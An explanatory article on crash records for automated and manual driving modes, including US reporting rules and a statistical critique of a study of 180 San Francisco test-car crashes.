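# Crash severity and crash type in automated and manual driving, and what the differences show about sharing control

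## Driving modes, crash records and what is being compared

Some cars on public roads can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves, but a person can also drive them. When one crashes during testing, the company that runs it usually has to tell a regulator whether the system or the person had control. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used those reports to study whether crashes in automated mode, with the system driving, differ from crashes in manual mode, with a person driving and the system off. They look at severity, meaning how badly a crash hurt people, and at crash type, especially rear-end crashes. Ren and colleagues compared the two modes factor by factor in a study of 180 San Francisco crashes (preprint 2021, journal version 2022).

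If automated and manual driving fail in different conditions, there is reason to hand over control in some places and not in others, which matters to everyone who shares the road with these cars. The answer depends a good deal on whether the person or the system is counted as driving, and on which crashes are recorded.

### Who is driving

The Society of Automotive Engineers maintains a scale that grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same scale in its crash-reporting order, currently the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Level 0 means no automation. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both at once, but the driver must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to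 take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no such person within the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere.

The important distinction for crash records is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems up to Level 2 are driver assistance, while those from Level 3 up are what regulators call automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 rulebook of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines that task as steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination.

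This distinction is slightly less clear for test cars. A prototype robotaxi with an employee behind the wheel still counts as an automated driving system, because the level describes the system's design, regardless of whether someone is supervising it. But the employee must monitor the road and be ready to take over at once, much like a Level 2 driver. So a crash "in automated mode" in the older test records usually involved a system under human supervision.

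A disengagement is the switch from automated to manual mode during a test drive. The test driver can start it, or the system can, after a fault or in a situation it can't handle. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) counted 5,326 disengagements in the state between September 2014 and January 2017, and only 26 crashes up to March 2017, so nearly all disengagements end without a crash. The driver's part in a disengagement is the takeover, which means resuming control, with or without a request from the system. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so the system has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

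Engineers use "human-machine co-driving" in two senses. In one, driver and system take turns, and at any instant exactly one of them has the car. In the other, shared control, both act on the controls together: the driver turns the wheel while a motor in the steering column adds its own torque. A simple version makes the steering command a weighted sum,

command = α × (driver's input) + (1 − α) × (system's input),

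where α lies between 0 and 1 and may change from moment to moment. Taking turns is then the special case in which α is only ever 0 or 1. Crash reports have an entry for the mode and nothing for α. They can therefore teach something about handovers, but any lesson for shared control is an extrapolation.

### Severity and crash type

Police in the United States usually grade crash severity on the five-level KABCO scale. K is a death, A a suspected serious injury, B a suspected minor injury, C a possible injury (someone complains of pain but shows no wound) and O no apparent injury. A crash takes the grade of the most severely injured person. Officers often assign grades at the roadside, so the distinction between C and O is imprecise.

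Researchers who study test cars often reduce the five-grade severity scale to injury or no injury, because so few crashes hurt anyone that five grades would leave most cells in a table empty. Of the 26 crashes that Favarò and colleagues tabulated, only two caused injuries, which were whiplash and minor neck or back complaints. But the two-level scale puts a stiff neck and a death in the same category.

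Crash type describes how the vehicles met, such as rear-end, sideswipe or at an angle. For rear-end crashes, the record also needs to show which vehicle struck the other. The same table includes two examples from 2016, both in manual mode. In May, a Nissan test car scuffed its front on another vehicle's rear bumper, and in August, another vehicle ran into the back of a stationary Google car. Coding both simply as "rear-end" mixes how following drivers react to a test car with whether the test car itself stops in time.

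The most common kind of crash is one in which another vehicle hits the automated car. In 11 of the 16 crashes that Favarò and colleagues list in automated mode, the test car was standing still and the other vehicle was moving in the same direction. In *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to extract data from 970 California reports dated October 2014 to March 2026. The largest pattern they mention is the rear-end crash involving a stopped automated vehicle, at 266 cases (27.4%).

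### The records

California supplied most of the early evidence because, from September 2014, it required every company testing there to report its collisions. Companies report on form OL 316, which *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.48* long governed. That section gave them ten days to report any collision that caused injury, death or property damage, however minor the damage. Companies took this seriously, at least early on. Google, for example, reported two crashes in 2015 that damaged neither car. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had received 915 reports by January 9, 2026 (California DMV, 2026).

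A separate yearly form, OL 311R, listed disengagements and test mileage. In February 2026, the California DMV (2026) reported more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. According to a California State Assembly paper, 4.192 million of these were driverless. This complicates comparisons between modes, because a car with nobody in the driver's seat has no manual mode to compare with.

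The federal order dates from 2021 and applies nationwide to the companies NHTSA names in it, for Level 2 as well as for Levels 3 to 5. Since June 16, 2025 a company has had five days to report a crash that

- kills someone or sends someone to hospital,
- involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user,
- sets off an air bag, or
- for automated driving systems only, ends with a tow truck.

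Companies must include less serious crashes of automated driving systems in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that sum, they report a crash only if their car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something. The reports therefore omit crashes below the threshold in which someone else hits the automated car. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, that it wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hits a stationary car, because "fender benders" seldom help it find defects. This is reasonable for investigating defects, but researchers studying rear-end crashes lose part of the largest category.

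In the same notice, NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year from automated driving systems and 3,704 reports from Level 2 systems. The agency is keeping the order unchanged for now and plans to make it a formal regulation.

The Level 2 data is the weaker of the two sets. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer whose cars transmit little data may never learn of a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better telemetry may report more crashes for that reason alone. It also notes that under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse.

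### Which mode goes on the form

If a test driver sees trouble and grabs the wheel one second before a crash, a literal reading of California's older definition makes the crash manual, or "conventional" on the form. That definition, in the California Code of Regulations' *Section 227.02* (2024), has a car in autonomous mode when someone operates it "with the autonomous technology engaged". Under the federal order, the same crash counts as one with the system engaged, because NHTSA includes any use of the system from 30 seconds before the crash begins until it ends. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. NHTSA's reasons are that handoffs take time and drivers may be confused about who has control.

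Both conventions can misattribute crashes. The literal one can count a crash as manual when the system created the danger and returned control just before impact. The federal one can include crashes that a person had ample time to cause alone, because a car at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds.

Favarò and colleagues sensibly sort crashes into three categories: 16 in automated mode, 4 in manual mode and 6 in which the driver had manually disengaged the system. Two crashes caused injury, one in automated mode and one after a disengagement. If the 6 disengagement crashes are counted as automated, 2 of 22 automated crashes caused injury and none of the 4 manual ones did. If they are counted as manual, the figures become 1 of 16 and 1 of 10, and manual mode has the higher share of injury crashes. These numbers are too small to show which mode is safer, but later studies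 face the same choice about how to count disengagements, with only a few times as many injuries.

Since April 28, 2026, companies have had to send California the same crash reports they must send NHTSA, on the same terms, so they no longer have to report a test car's crash to either agency if the driver had been in control for more than 30 seconds. The manual-mode crashes in OL 316 reports, which every study of the same cars in two modes uses as its comparison group, will presumably stop accumulating.

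California has also dropped disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the California DMV argues that they offered no meaningful safety insight because companies had to list every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Companies must now report system failures in which the test driver had to take over. These reports should be easier to interpret, but they leave out cases where the driver steps in early because a situation looks bad, which are of some interest for studying when control should change hands. Companies must also report hard braking by the system on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more, which may eventually help explain why other cars run into automated vehicles. Monthly reporting starts on August 26, 2026, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

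### Odds ratios and the mode difference

Most studies of crash reports express their results as odds ratios. The odds of injury are the number of crashes with an injury divided by the number without. The odds ratio for a factor such as darkness is the odds when the factor is present divided by the odds when it is absent. An odds ratio of 1 means the factor has no association with injury. The following example uses invented numbers, with 100 crashes in each mode.

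| Mode | Light | Injury | No injury | Odds of injury | Odds ratio for darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Dark | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Automated | Daylight | 10 | 60 | 0.17 | |
| Manual | Dark | 12 | 24 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Manual | Daylight | 16 | 48 | 0.33 | |

Darkness triples the odds of injury in automated mode and raises them by half in manual mode. The mode difference is the ratio of the two odds ratios, 3.0 / 1.5 = 2.0. Statisticians call it an interaction, and they usually estimate it with a single regression on all the crashes:

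log odds of injury = b₀ + b₁(dark) + b₂(automated) + b₃(dark × automated).

Here "dark" and "automated" are 1 or 0, and the mode difference is e raised to the power b₃.

In the dark, the odds are 0.50 in both modes. The whole difference between the modes comes from daylight, where the automated crashes are milder, so the table does not show that automated driving is worse in the dark.

Fitting a separate model for each mode can also suggest a difference between the modes that the data don't establish. With these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the automated odds ratio runs from 1.1 to 8.3, which excludes 1, while the manual one runs from 0.6 to 3.7, which includes 1. An analyst using separate models would list darkness as a significant factor in automated crashes only, and a reader would take that for a difference between the modes. But the interval for the mode difference itself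 runs from 0.5 to 7.7, so the data are compatible with no difference or with one in the opposite direction. The real San Francisco data include only 180 crashes, fewer than the 200 invented for this example.

### Shares and rates

Everything in the table is conditional on a crash having happened. It gives the share of crashes that injure, and that is a different quantity from injury crashes per mile. The two are linked by

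injury crashes per mile = crashes per mile × share of crashes that injure.

In the invented data, 20% of automated crashes and 28% of manual crashes cause injury. These percentages don't account for exposure, the amount of driving behind the counts. If the cars drove 2 million miles in automated mode and 4 million in manual mode, automated driving produced 10 injury crashes per million miles and manual driving produced 7. A mode with milder crashes can therefore still injure more people per mile if it crashes more often.

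The share of crashes that cause injury also changes when the reporting rules change. Suppose a new damage threshold removes 40 of the 80 automated crashes without injury from the reports. The share rises from 20% to 33%, even though driving hasn't changed and there are still 10 injury crashes per million miles. Studies that pool reports from before and after June 2025 have to account for this effect.

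US road deaths show how much exposure matters. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives 44,525 deaths in 1976 and 39,345 in 2024, a fall of about 12%. Deaths per 100 million miles fell by nearly two thirds, from 3.35 to 1.20.

### Three comparisons

The San Francisco study and others like it compare the same test cars in automated and manual modes, so the vehicles, the companies and often the streets are the same. The driving can still differ between modes because people choose when to use the system. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined this problem in privately owned Teslas. Drivers did 93% of their miles with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on roads with speed limits of 55 miles an hour or more, compared with only 30% of their miles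 without it. Tesla's published figures implied a 43% lower crash rate with Autopilot than with active safety features alone. After Goodall adjusted for road type, the difference fell to 10%. Test drivers are also company employees at work, so their manual driving may not be representative of other people's.

Other researchers compare automated cars with ordinary human-driven ones, often matching crashes by place and circumstances. This comparison includes the drivers most people care about, but the two sets of crash records have different reporting thresholds. Companies testing in California reported crashes as minor as a scuffed bumper, while ordinary drivers often don't report their crashes at all. Goodall cites estimates that 15% of injury crashes and 24% of damage-only crashes are never reported to the police. Because minor crashes are more likely to be missing, the records make human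 drivers' crashes look more severe on average than they are.

Crash rates per mile avoid the problem with shares, but they require mileage data and a benchmark, the human crash rate for comparable driving. NHTSA does not collect mileage under its order, and in its May 2026 notice it declined to start. Scanlon and colleagues, all at the robotaxi company Waymo, write that to their knowledge only Waymo has published both crash and mileage data for a deployed fleet. So the best-documented rates concern one company, and its own staff produced many of the analyses. The benchmark also needs care because it depends on where the fleet drives. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco that was first tested in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved into busier districts, and the human benchmark for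 its driving rose to more than 30% above the county's.

When mileage data were missing, some earlier studies of safety technology estimated exposure from a type of crash that the technology should not affect, often rear-end crashes in which the equipped car was struck. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that this can work for automated driving, because the system controls everything the car does, including how it brakes in front of other people. The new Californian data will not provide a manual-mode crash rate for the test cars either, because the mileage rule specifies miles driven in automated mode and does not mention manual miles.

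## The San Francisco study of 180 crashes

The San Francisco study has two versions. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes*, modelled both injury and rear-end crashes. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crash Severity under Autonomous and Conventional Driving*, kept only the injury models, with the same odds ratios. The aim of both was to find out which conditions matter more when the system drives and which when a person does, partly so that driver and system could compensate for each other's weaknesses.

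The raw counts support one difference between the modes. Rear-end crashes made up a larger share of automated crashes than of manual ones. The evidence for the study's main result, the factor-by-factor differences, is much weaker.

### The crashes and the factors

Ren and colleagues studied 180 San Francisco crashes from reports that companies had filed with California between May 2018 and March 2021. The cars were in automated mode in 96 of the crashes and in manual mode in 84. Cars belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, were in 132 of the crashes. Zoox had 28, Waymo had 17, and Lyft and Aurora had three between them.

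The researchers counted a crash as automated if the system stayed engaged throughout or the test driver took over before the impact. They found the takeovers by matching crashes to yearly disengagement records by date, manufacturer and vehicle type, and by reading the crash descriptions for any the records had missed. They counted a crash as manual if its report stressed that a person had been driving and did not mention a disengagement, and the records held no match.

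They then assembled 39 factors that might explain the outcome: 14 about the surroundings, 14 about the road and 11 about the vehicle. They took the time, weather, lighting and movement of the car from the crash reports. From a city database called TransBASE, they manually linked each crash site to data such as transit lines, bike lanes, parking, slope and the number of daily visitors to the area. They split every continuous measure into bands. For example, they classed streets by whether the slope was steeper than 3%.

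Six of the 39 factors describe disengagements, including whether one took place, who started it and whether the car was slowing down. The researchers coded all six as absent in all 84 manual crashes, because a crash with a disengagement could not count as manual. Manually driven cars also slow down, but the data don't record it, so "deceleration" could appear as a factor only in automated mode.

### The model

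For each mode and each outcome, the researchers fitted a separate two-level logistic regression. Without the terms for which they print no estimates, the equation is

log(πᵢⱼ / (1 − πᵢⱼ)) = γ₀ + u₀ⱼ + Σₚ (γₚ + uₚⱼ) xₚᵢⱼ.

Here πᵢⱼ is the probability that crash i in group j caused an injury (or, in the other models, that it was a rear-end crash), so the left side is the log odds. On the right,

- γ₀ is the baseline for all crashes,
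- xₚᵢⱼ is 1 if factor p was present in the crash and 0 if not,
- γₚ is the average effect of that factor, and e raised to the power γₚ is its odds ratio,
- u₀ⱼ moves the baseline up or down for group j, and
- uₚⱼ lets the effect of factor p differ from group to group.

A group is all the cars of one company and one model year, such as Cruise's 2020 cars. Crashes within a group probably resemble each other because the cars share sensors and software. An ordinary regression would treat those crashes as independent and make the evidence look stronger than it is. The model assumes that the u terms come from normal distributions centred on zero, which pulls the estimates for a group with very few crashes towards the overall average. Each model lets only one or two factors vary between groups.

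Ren and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior distribution for each coefficient and updates it with the data. They had no earlier findings they wanted to include, so they chose nearly flat priors, normal distributions with mean 0 and a spread parameter of 1,000. They simulated the updated distributions with two chains of 15,000 draws, discarding the first 5,000 of each. They counted a factor as significant if the 95% interval for its odds ratio excluded 1.

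The researchers chose among models using two scores, WAIC and LOO, which estimate how well a model would predict new crashes. Lower scores are better. In the automated injury model, adding the company-and-year groups reduced WAIC from 74.4 to 64.5, and letting the effect of a moving car vary between groups reduced it to 62.8. Grouping crashes by type instead gave a WAIC of 65.1.

### The odds ratios

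The final injury models contain eight factors for automated mode and seven for manual mode, counting each band of daily visitors separately. A dash means the factor is not in that mode's final model.

| Factor (injury) | Automated: odds ratio (95% interval) | Manual: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest daily visitors (under 3,418) | 0.85 (0.76–0.95) | 0.36 (0.21–0.64) |
| 3,418 to 11,982 visitors | – | 0.38 (0.25–0.59) |
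| 11,982 to 40,040 visitors | – | 0.41 (0.27–0.61) |
| Bike lane | 1.22 (1.08–1.38) | 1.42 (1.19–1.70) |
| Test car moving | 1.57 (1.13–2.18) | 1.25 (1.02–1.57) |
| Transit line | 1.48 (1.06–2.05) | – |
| Sidewalks on both sides | 1.27 (1.03–1.57) | – |
| Mixed land use | 1.19 (1.02–1.38) | – |
| Rain | 1.09 (1.03–1.16) | – |
| Daytime | 0.79 (0.66–0.96) | – |
| Test car turning | – | 1.22 (1.02–1.51) |
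| More than two lanes | – | 1.19 (1.01–1.40) |

The rear-end models, from the preprint, share only two factors.

| Factor (rear-end crash) | Automated: odds ratio (95% interval) | Manual: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Test car turning | 1.67 (1.01–2.75) | 1.30 (1.00–1.65) |
| Divided median | 1.43 (1.02–2.01) | 1.46 (1.03–2.01) |
| Deceleration | 1.49 (1.03–2.23) | – |
| Street parking | 1.46 (1.09–1.95) | – |
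| Fewer than four driveways | 1.14 (1.05–1.23) | – |
| No pedestrian or non-motor vehicle involved | 1.13 (1.03–1.23) | – |
| Disengagement | 0.86 (0.75–0.99) | – |
| Trees | 0.81 (0.68–0.96) | – |
| Slope above 3% | – | 1.27 (1.02–1.55) |
| Bike lane | – | 0.76 (0.58–0.98) |
| Dry road | – | 0.72 (0.55–0.95) |
| Fewest daily visitors | – | 0.68 (0.55–0.86) |

Ren and colleagues often describe odds ratios as changes in likelihood, so that an odds ratio of 1.67 becomes a 67% increase. But 67% is the increase in the odds, and the probability rises by less. Rear-end crashes make up 59% of the automated crashes, and multiplying their odds by 1.67 raises that share to 71%, a relative increase of about a fifth.

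Turning reduces the likelihood of a rear-end crash, more so in automated mode, according to the preprint's abstract and conclusion, but increases it according to the table and discussion. The abstract and conclusion are probably wrong, since the coefficients, the odds ratios and the discussion all agree. Either result is plausible, though, because a turning car slows down in front of the traffic behind it, which can lead to rear-end crashes, and also crosses other people's paths, which leads to angle crashes.

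The researchers explain nearly every odds ratio, but all their explanations are conjecture. They suggest that visitor numbers matter less in automated mode because crowded areas make human drivers nervous, while the system brakes better and doesn't speed or get tired. They think bike lanes matter less for the system because its sensors perceive cyclists well. In their view, night and rain make automated crashes worse because cameras need light and rain blurs the edges of objects, whereas people become more vigilant in the dark and slow down. A moving automated car may be more dangerous than a moving manual one because other drivers behave aggressively around it. On steep streets, people may gather speed without noticing. For deceleration, they suggest that the system brakes in a way the human driver behind doesn't expect, a question other researchers have studied directly.

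Some of these explanations are plausible, but crash reports contain no speeds, sensor data or measures of attention, so the researchers couldn't test any of them. The explanations are also flexible enough to fit almost any result. The researchers attribute an odds ratio closer to 1 in automated mode to superior sensing, and a factor that appears only in automated mode to inferior sensing.

A few of the paper's explanations concern the wrong variable. The table shows more rear-end crashes on streets with fewer than four driveways, but the discussion is about roads with four lanes or fewer, and suggests that narrow roads make it harder for automated and ordinary cars to follow each other. Similarly, the sidewalk result is discussed as a result about crosswalks. The paper also gives two explanations for the street parking result. According to the discussion, parked cars hide pedestrians and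 so force emergency braking. According to the conclusion, parking gives the street a standard layout that the system can easily identify, which would be a reason to expect fewer crashes.

### The raw counts

The simplest comparison needs no model. Of the 96 automated crashes, 57 were rear-end crashes (59%), compared with 34 of the 84 manual ones (40%). The odds ratio is (57 × 50) / (39 × 34), or about 2.1. The standard error of its logarithm is

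√(1/57 + 1/39 + 1/34 + 1/50) = 0.30,

and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.2 to 3.9. So the automated crashes were more often rear-end crashes, and chance alone is an unlikely reason.

There may be other reasons. The manual crashes more often involved a pedestrian or a non-motor vehicle such as a bicycle (26 of 84, compared with 18 of 96 automated crashes), and few such crashes can be rear-end crashes in the usual sense. If none were, rear-end crashes make up 73% of the remaining crashes in automated mode and 59% in manual mode. The odds ratio falls only slightly, to 1.9, but its interval runs from 0.9 to 4.0. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier work in which other vehicles mostly hit the automated car from behind, but their own variable records only whether a crash was rear-end, not which car struck the other.

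The difference is smaller for injuries. There were 22 injury crashes in automated mode (23%) and 14 in manual mode (17%, although the text and a chart give 18%). The odds ratio is about 1.5, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.1, so the odds of injury in an automated crash could be somewhat lower than in a manual one or about three times as high. These are shares of crashes, so they can't show which mode injures more people per mile.

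### Testing the differences between modes

Ren and colleagues conclude that rain, mixed land use, transit lines and night driving make crashes worse in automated mode but not in manual mode, because these factors are significant in one model and not in the other. As in the invented darkness example, this does not show that the modes differ. *Investigating Heterogeneity of Effects and Associations Using Interaction Terms* lists this as a common misinterpretation, and adds that two estimates may differ because of differences between the groups that the analyst has not fully controlled for. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes experimenters who reasoned in the same way. They concluded that the hormone oxytocin specifically affects trust because its effect was significant in a trust game (p = 0.04) and not in a game of pure risk (p = 0.98).

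Even a large gap in p-values can reflect a small difference between results. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, compares p = 0.2, which most people would ignore, with p = 0.005, which most would consider strong evidence. The two results are only 1.5 standard errors apart. If they come from separate experiments of the same size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, so the difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

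Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, give a test that works from published results alone. It takes the two coefficients and divides their difference by its standard error:

z = (γ_automated − γ_manual) / √(SE²_automated + SE²_manual).

A z value above about 2 or below about −2 would be surprising if the true effects were equal. In their example, hormone replacement therapy reduced fractures by 33% in younger women, which was significant, and by 12% in older women, which was not. The test gave z = −1.24, so there was no good evidence that the effect depended on age.

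Five factors appear in both of a pair of models in the San Francisco study, so the test is possible for them.

| Factor | Outcome | Automated coefficient (SE) | Manual coefficient (SE) | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest daily visitors | Injury | −0.16 (0.10) | −1.01 (0.28) | 2.9 |
| Bike lane | Injury | 0.20 (0.09) | 0.35 (0.09) | 1.2 |
| Test car moving | Injury | 0.45 (0.28) | 0.22 (0.11) | 0.8 |
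| Test car turning | Rear-end | 0.51 (0.39) | 0.26 (0.12) | 0.6 |
| Divided median | Rear-end | 0.36 (0.20) | 0.38 (0.17) | 0.1 |

Only the result for daily visitors passes. Altman and Bland also show how to recover standard errors from the widths of the intervals. That method gives 3.0, 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.1, so the conclusion is the same.

The daily visitors result depends on very few crashes, because its reference group, the busiest areas, contains only five in each mode. In manual mode, the three quieter bands have almost the same odds ratio (0.36, 0.38 and 0.41), although visitor numbers vary more than tenfold between them. So injuries don't become steadily more common as areas get busier, and the five crashes in the busiest areas just look worse than the rest. If one of those five had caused an injury, the raw odds ratio for all the quieter areas together would be 0.79, and if two had,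 it would be 0.27. A difference of one injury could therefore account for the whole gap between the modes.

The two odds ratios may not be comparable. The automated model includes only the quietest of the three bands. If the researchers dropped the other two, the automated odds ratio compares quiet areas with all other areas, while the manual one compares quiet areas with the five crashes in the busiest areas.

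Factors that appear in only one model can't be tested for a difference between modes, because the published tables don't give their coefficients in the other mode. Daytime's absence from the manual model is little evidence of such a difference, since only 15 manual crashes happened at night and only 14 caused injuries. With so few, the 95% interval around a manual odds ratio for daytime would extend by a factor of about 4.5 in each direction. Even if the odds ratio were the same in manual mode as in automated mode, 0.79, this sample would almost certainly fail to detect the effect.

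The same arithmetic gives the smallest difference between modes that a study of this size could detect. In the most favourable case, where a factor is present in exactly half the crashes in each mode, one odds ratio would have to be about 4.4 times the other for the difference to be significant with 22 and 14 injuries. For rear-end crashes, it would have to be 3.3 times as large. The largest such ratio in the published tables is 2.4, for daily visitors, and the ratio for turning is 1.3. To have a 50% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.3, the study would need more than 4,000 crashes, over four times as many as companies had reported to California by January 2026.

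### Intervals that are too narrow

The published intervals are narrower than such a small sample allows.

Rain is the clearest case. It was raining in three of the 96 automated crashes and three of the 84 manual ones. The odds ratio for rain in automated crashes is 1.09, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.16, but three crashes are too few to establish a 9% increase in the odds. If one of them caused an injury, the raw odds ratio would be 1.7, with an interval from 0.15 to 20. It would be zero with no injuries and 7.3 with two.

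The preprint gives a standard error of 0.27 for rain, but the interval next to it corresponds to a standard error of 0.03. If 0.27 is right, the interval should run from 0.64 to 1.86 and rain is not significant. Other rows have the same problem. By the printed standard errors, 12 of the 16 factors in the two automated models are less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, although the preprint describes all 16 as significant. The other four are daytime, transit lines and bike lanes for injuries, and street parking for rear-end crashes. In the manual models, only the number of lanes is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

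Those standard errors are too small. The formula used for the raw counts gives its lowest value when the crashes are spread evenly over the four cells. For the 96 automated crashes, that is 24 per cell and a standard error of √(4/24) = 0.41. Adjusting for other factors or adding groups can only increase this minimum unless the prior supplies information, and these priors were nearly flat. The printed standard errors for the 16 automated factors are all below the minimum, running from 0.08 to 0.39. For manual mode, the minimum is 0.44 and the printed values run from 0.09 to 0.28.

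This undermines the one difference that passed the test. The manual coefficient on daily visitors, which compares 32 crashes with five, has a printed standard error of 0.28, but the true minimum is 0.96. With the smallest standard errors the counts permit, z falls from 2.9 to at most 0.8.

The injury tables also suggest an error in calculating or copying the results. The automated table has an intercept of 0.45, which gives even a crash with every protective factor and no harmful one a 51% chance of causing injury. Only 23% of the automated crashes caused injury. If the intercept's minus sign was left out by mistake, the chance is still 30%. The manual table implies a chance of at least 43%, compared with 17% observed. The rear-end tables fit the data better. With every factor at its average, they imply that about 53% of automated crashes and 49% of manual crashes are rear-end, compared with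 59% and 40% observed.

The WAIC scores are also inconsistent with the odds ratios. A model with no factors, which gave every automated crash the same 23% chance of injury, would score about 105. The published model scores 62.8, but its odds ratios are far too close to 1 to produce an improvement of that size.

One of the rear-end results also seems implausible. Crashes with a pedestrian or cyclist should be rear-end crashes much less often than crashes between two cars, but the odds ratio for having no pedestrian or cyclist involved is only 1.13. Before adjustment, a ratio that low would mean that about ten of the 18 automated-mode crashes with a pedestrian or cyclist were rear-end crashes.

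A stronger prior than the one described could have narrowed the intervals. But a prior centred on zero would also have pulled the estimates towards zero, so it would not have made rain significant. The cause isn't clear from the published material. Until someone refits the models, it seems best to treat the odds ratios as unverified and disregard the intervals.

### Too many factors for the injuries

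Even with correct arithmetic, the injury models would have had too few injuries for their number of coefficients. Statisticians often judge a logistic model by its events per variable, the number of cases in the rarer outcome divided by the number of coefficients. The automated injury model has 22 injuries for eight coefficients, or 2.8 per coefficient, and the manual one has 14 for seven, or 2.0.

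A common rule calls for at least ten events per variable. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion for binary logistic regression analysis* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) concludes from simulations that the evidence for this rule is weak, because the problems also depend on other factors, such as total sample size. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss the San Francisco study only for having fewer than ten. But the paper also finds that having few events biases coefficients away from zero, and it cites a study with a more lenient conclusion, in which severe problems appeared mainly at two to four events per variable. Both San Francisco injury models are in that range. The rear-end models are somewhat better, with about five or six.

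The counts above also make the models look better than they are, because the researchers chose the seven or eight factors from 39 candidates. Even if none of the 39 had a real effect, about two would pass a 5% test by luck in each model. Choosing the best-scoring set and then reporting that every factor in it is significant hides the role of luck.

The usual symptom of too few events is an implausibly large odds ratio. In *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023) cite a study of newborn deaths with 17 events and 14 covariates. The odds ratio for excess amniotic fluid was 21 before adjustment and 60 after it, and the increase probably reflects the sparse data more than a real correction. The San Francisco odds ratios look modest by comparison, which is another reason to doubt them, because so few injuries and nearly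 flat priors would usually produce larger ones.

### Whether the two sets of crashes are comparable

Ren and colleagues plotted ten driving conditions for automated and manual driving, found the proportions similar and concluded that the crashes were comparable. That is fair for intersections, speed limits and street width, but their table of counts shows large differences elsewhere.

| Condition | Automated (96 crashes) | Manual (84 crashes) |
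|---|---|---|
| In the dark | 54 (56%) | 5 (6%) |
| At night | 36 (38%) | 15 (18%) |
| Test car turning | 12 (13%) | 31 (37%) |
| Commercial district | 26 (27%) | 8 (10%) |
| Pedestrian or non-motor vehicle involved | 18 (19%) | 26 (31%) |
| Cruise car | 79 (82%) | 53 (63%) |

Lighting differs most between automated and manual crashes, but it was not among the ten conditions in the plot, which included night, turning and land use. A company that ran its automated tests late in the evening and had people drive the cars by day would produce this difference, however good its software was.

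The lighting and time-of-day entries are also hard to reconcile. Together they imply that at least 18 automated crashes happened in the dark during the daytime, and at least ten manual ones in daylight at night. Dusk, dawn and winter evenings may explain some of these. But it matters which variable is right, because the injury model uses time of day, while the explanation for its result relies on how cameras perform in poor light.

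Separate models can adjust for such differences within each mode, but they can't make up for missing data. The study has only five manual crashes in the dark, too few to show how well people handle darkness, so it can't show that the automated system handles it worse.

### Crashes in which control had already changed hands

In 36 (38%) of the 96 "automated" crashes, the system had disengaged before the impact. The test driver started 35 of these disengagements, and the system started one. A person was therefore in control at impact in all 36 crashes, even though they are meant to show how the system performs.

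Like the federal 30-second rule, this way of counting avoids overlooking the system's part in a crash, but it can also attribute a driver's mistakes to the system. The researchers recorded reckless or otherwise unwanted behaviour by another road user in 19 of the automated crashes, and by the test car in only one.

The choice matters most for injuries, but the tables don't show how many of the 36 crashes caused one. If the share was the same as in the other automated crashes, about eight did. Moving all 36 to manual mode would then leave 23% of automated crashes and 18% of manual crashes with an injury. If more than ten of the 36 caused an injury, moving them would give manual mode the higher share. The rear-end difference is less sensitive to the choice, because at least 27 of the 36 would have to be rear-end crashes to reverse it. The odds ratio for disengagement (0.86) is weak evidence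 that these crashes were rear-end crashes less often than the others.

These crashes are the most relevant to sharing control, so the San Francisco study would have been better with a separate category for them, like the one Favarò and colleagues used. Disengagement appears only as one factor in the study's automated rear-end model, and not at all in its injury models.

### What the Bayesian method can repair

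The two-level structure accounts for similarities between crashes from the same fleet and prevents a company with eight or nine crashes from having an outsized influence. Its benefit is limited here because Cruise accounts for 82% of the automated crashes. Model year is also a rough guide to technology, because companies update the software of cars they already own.

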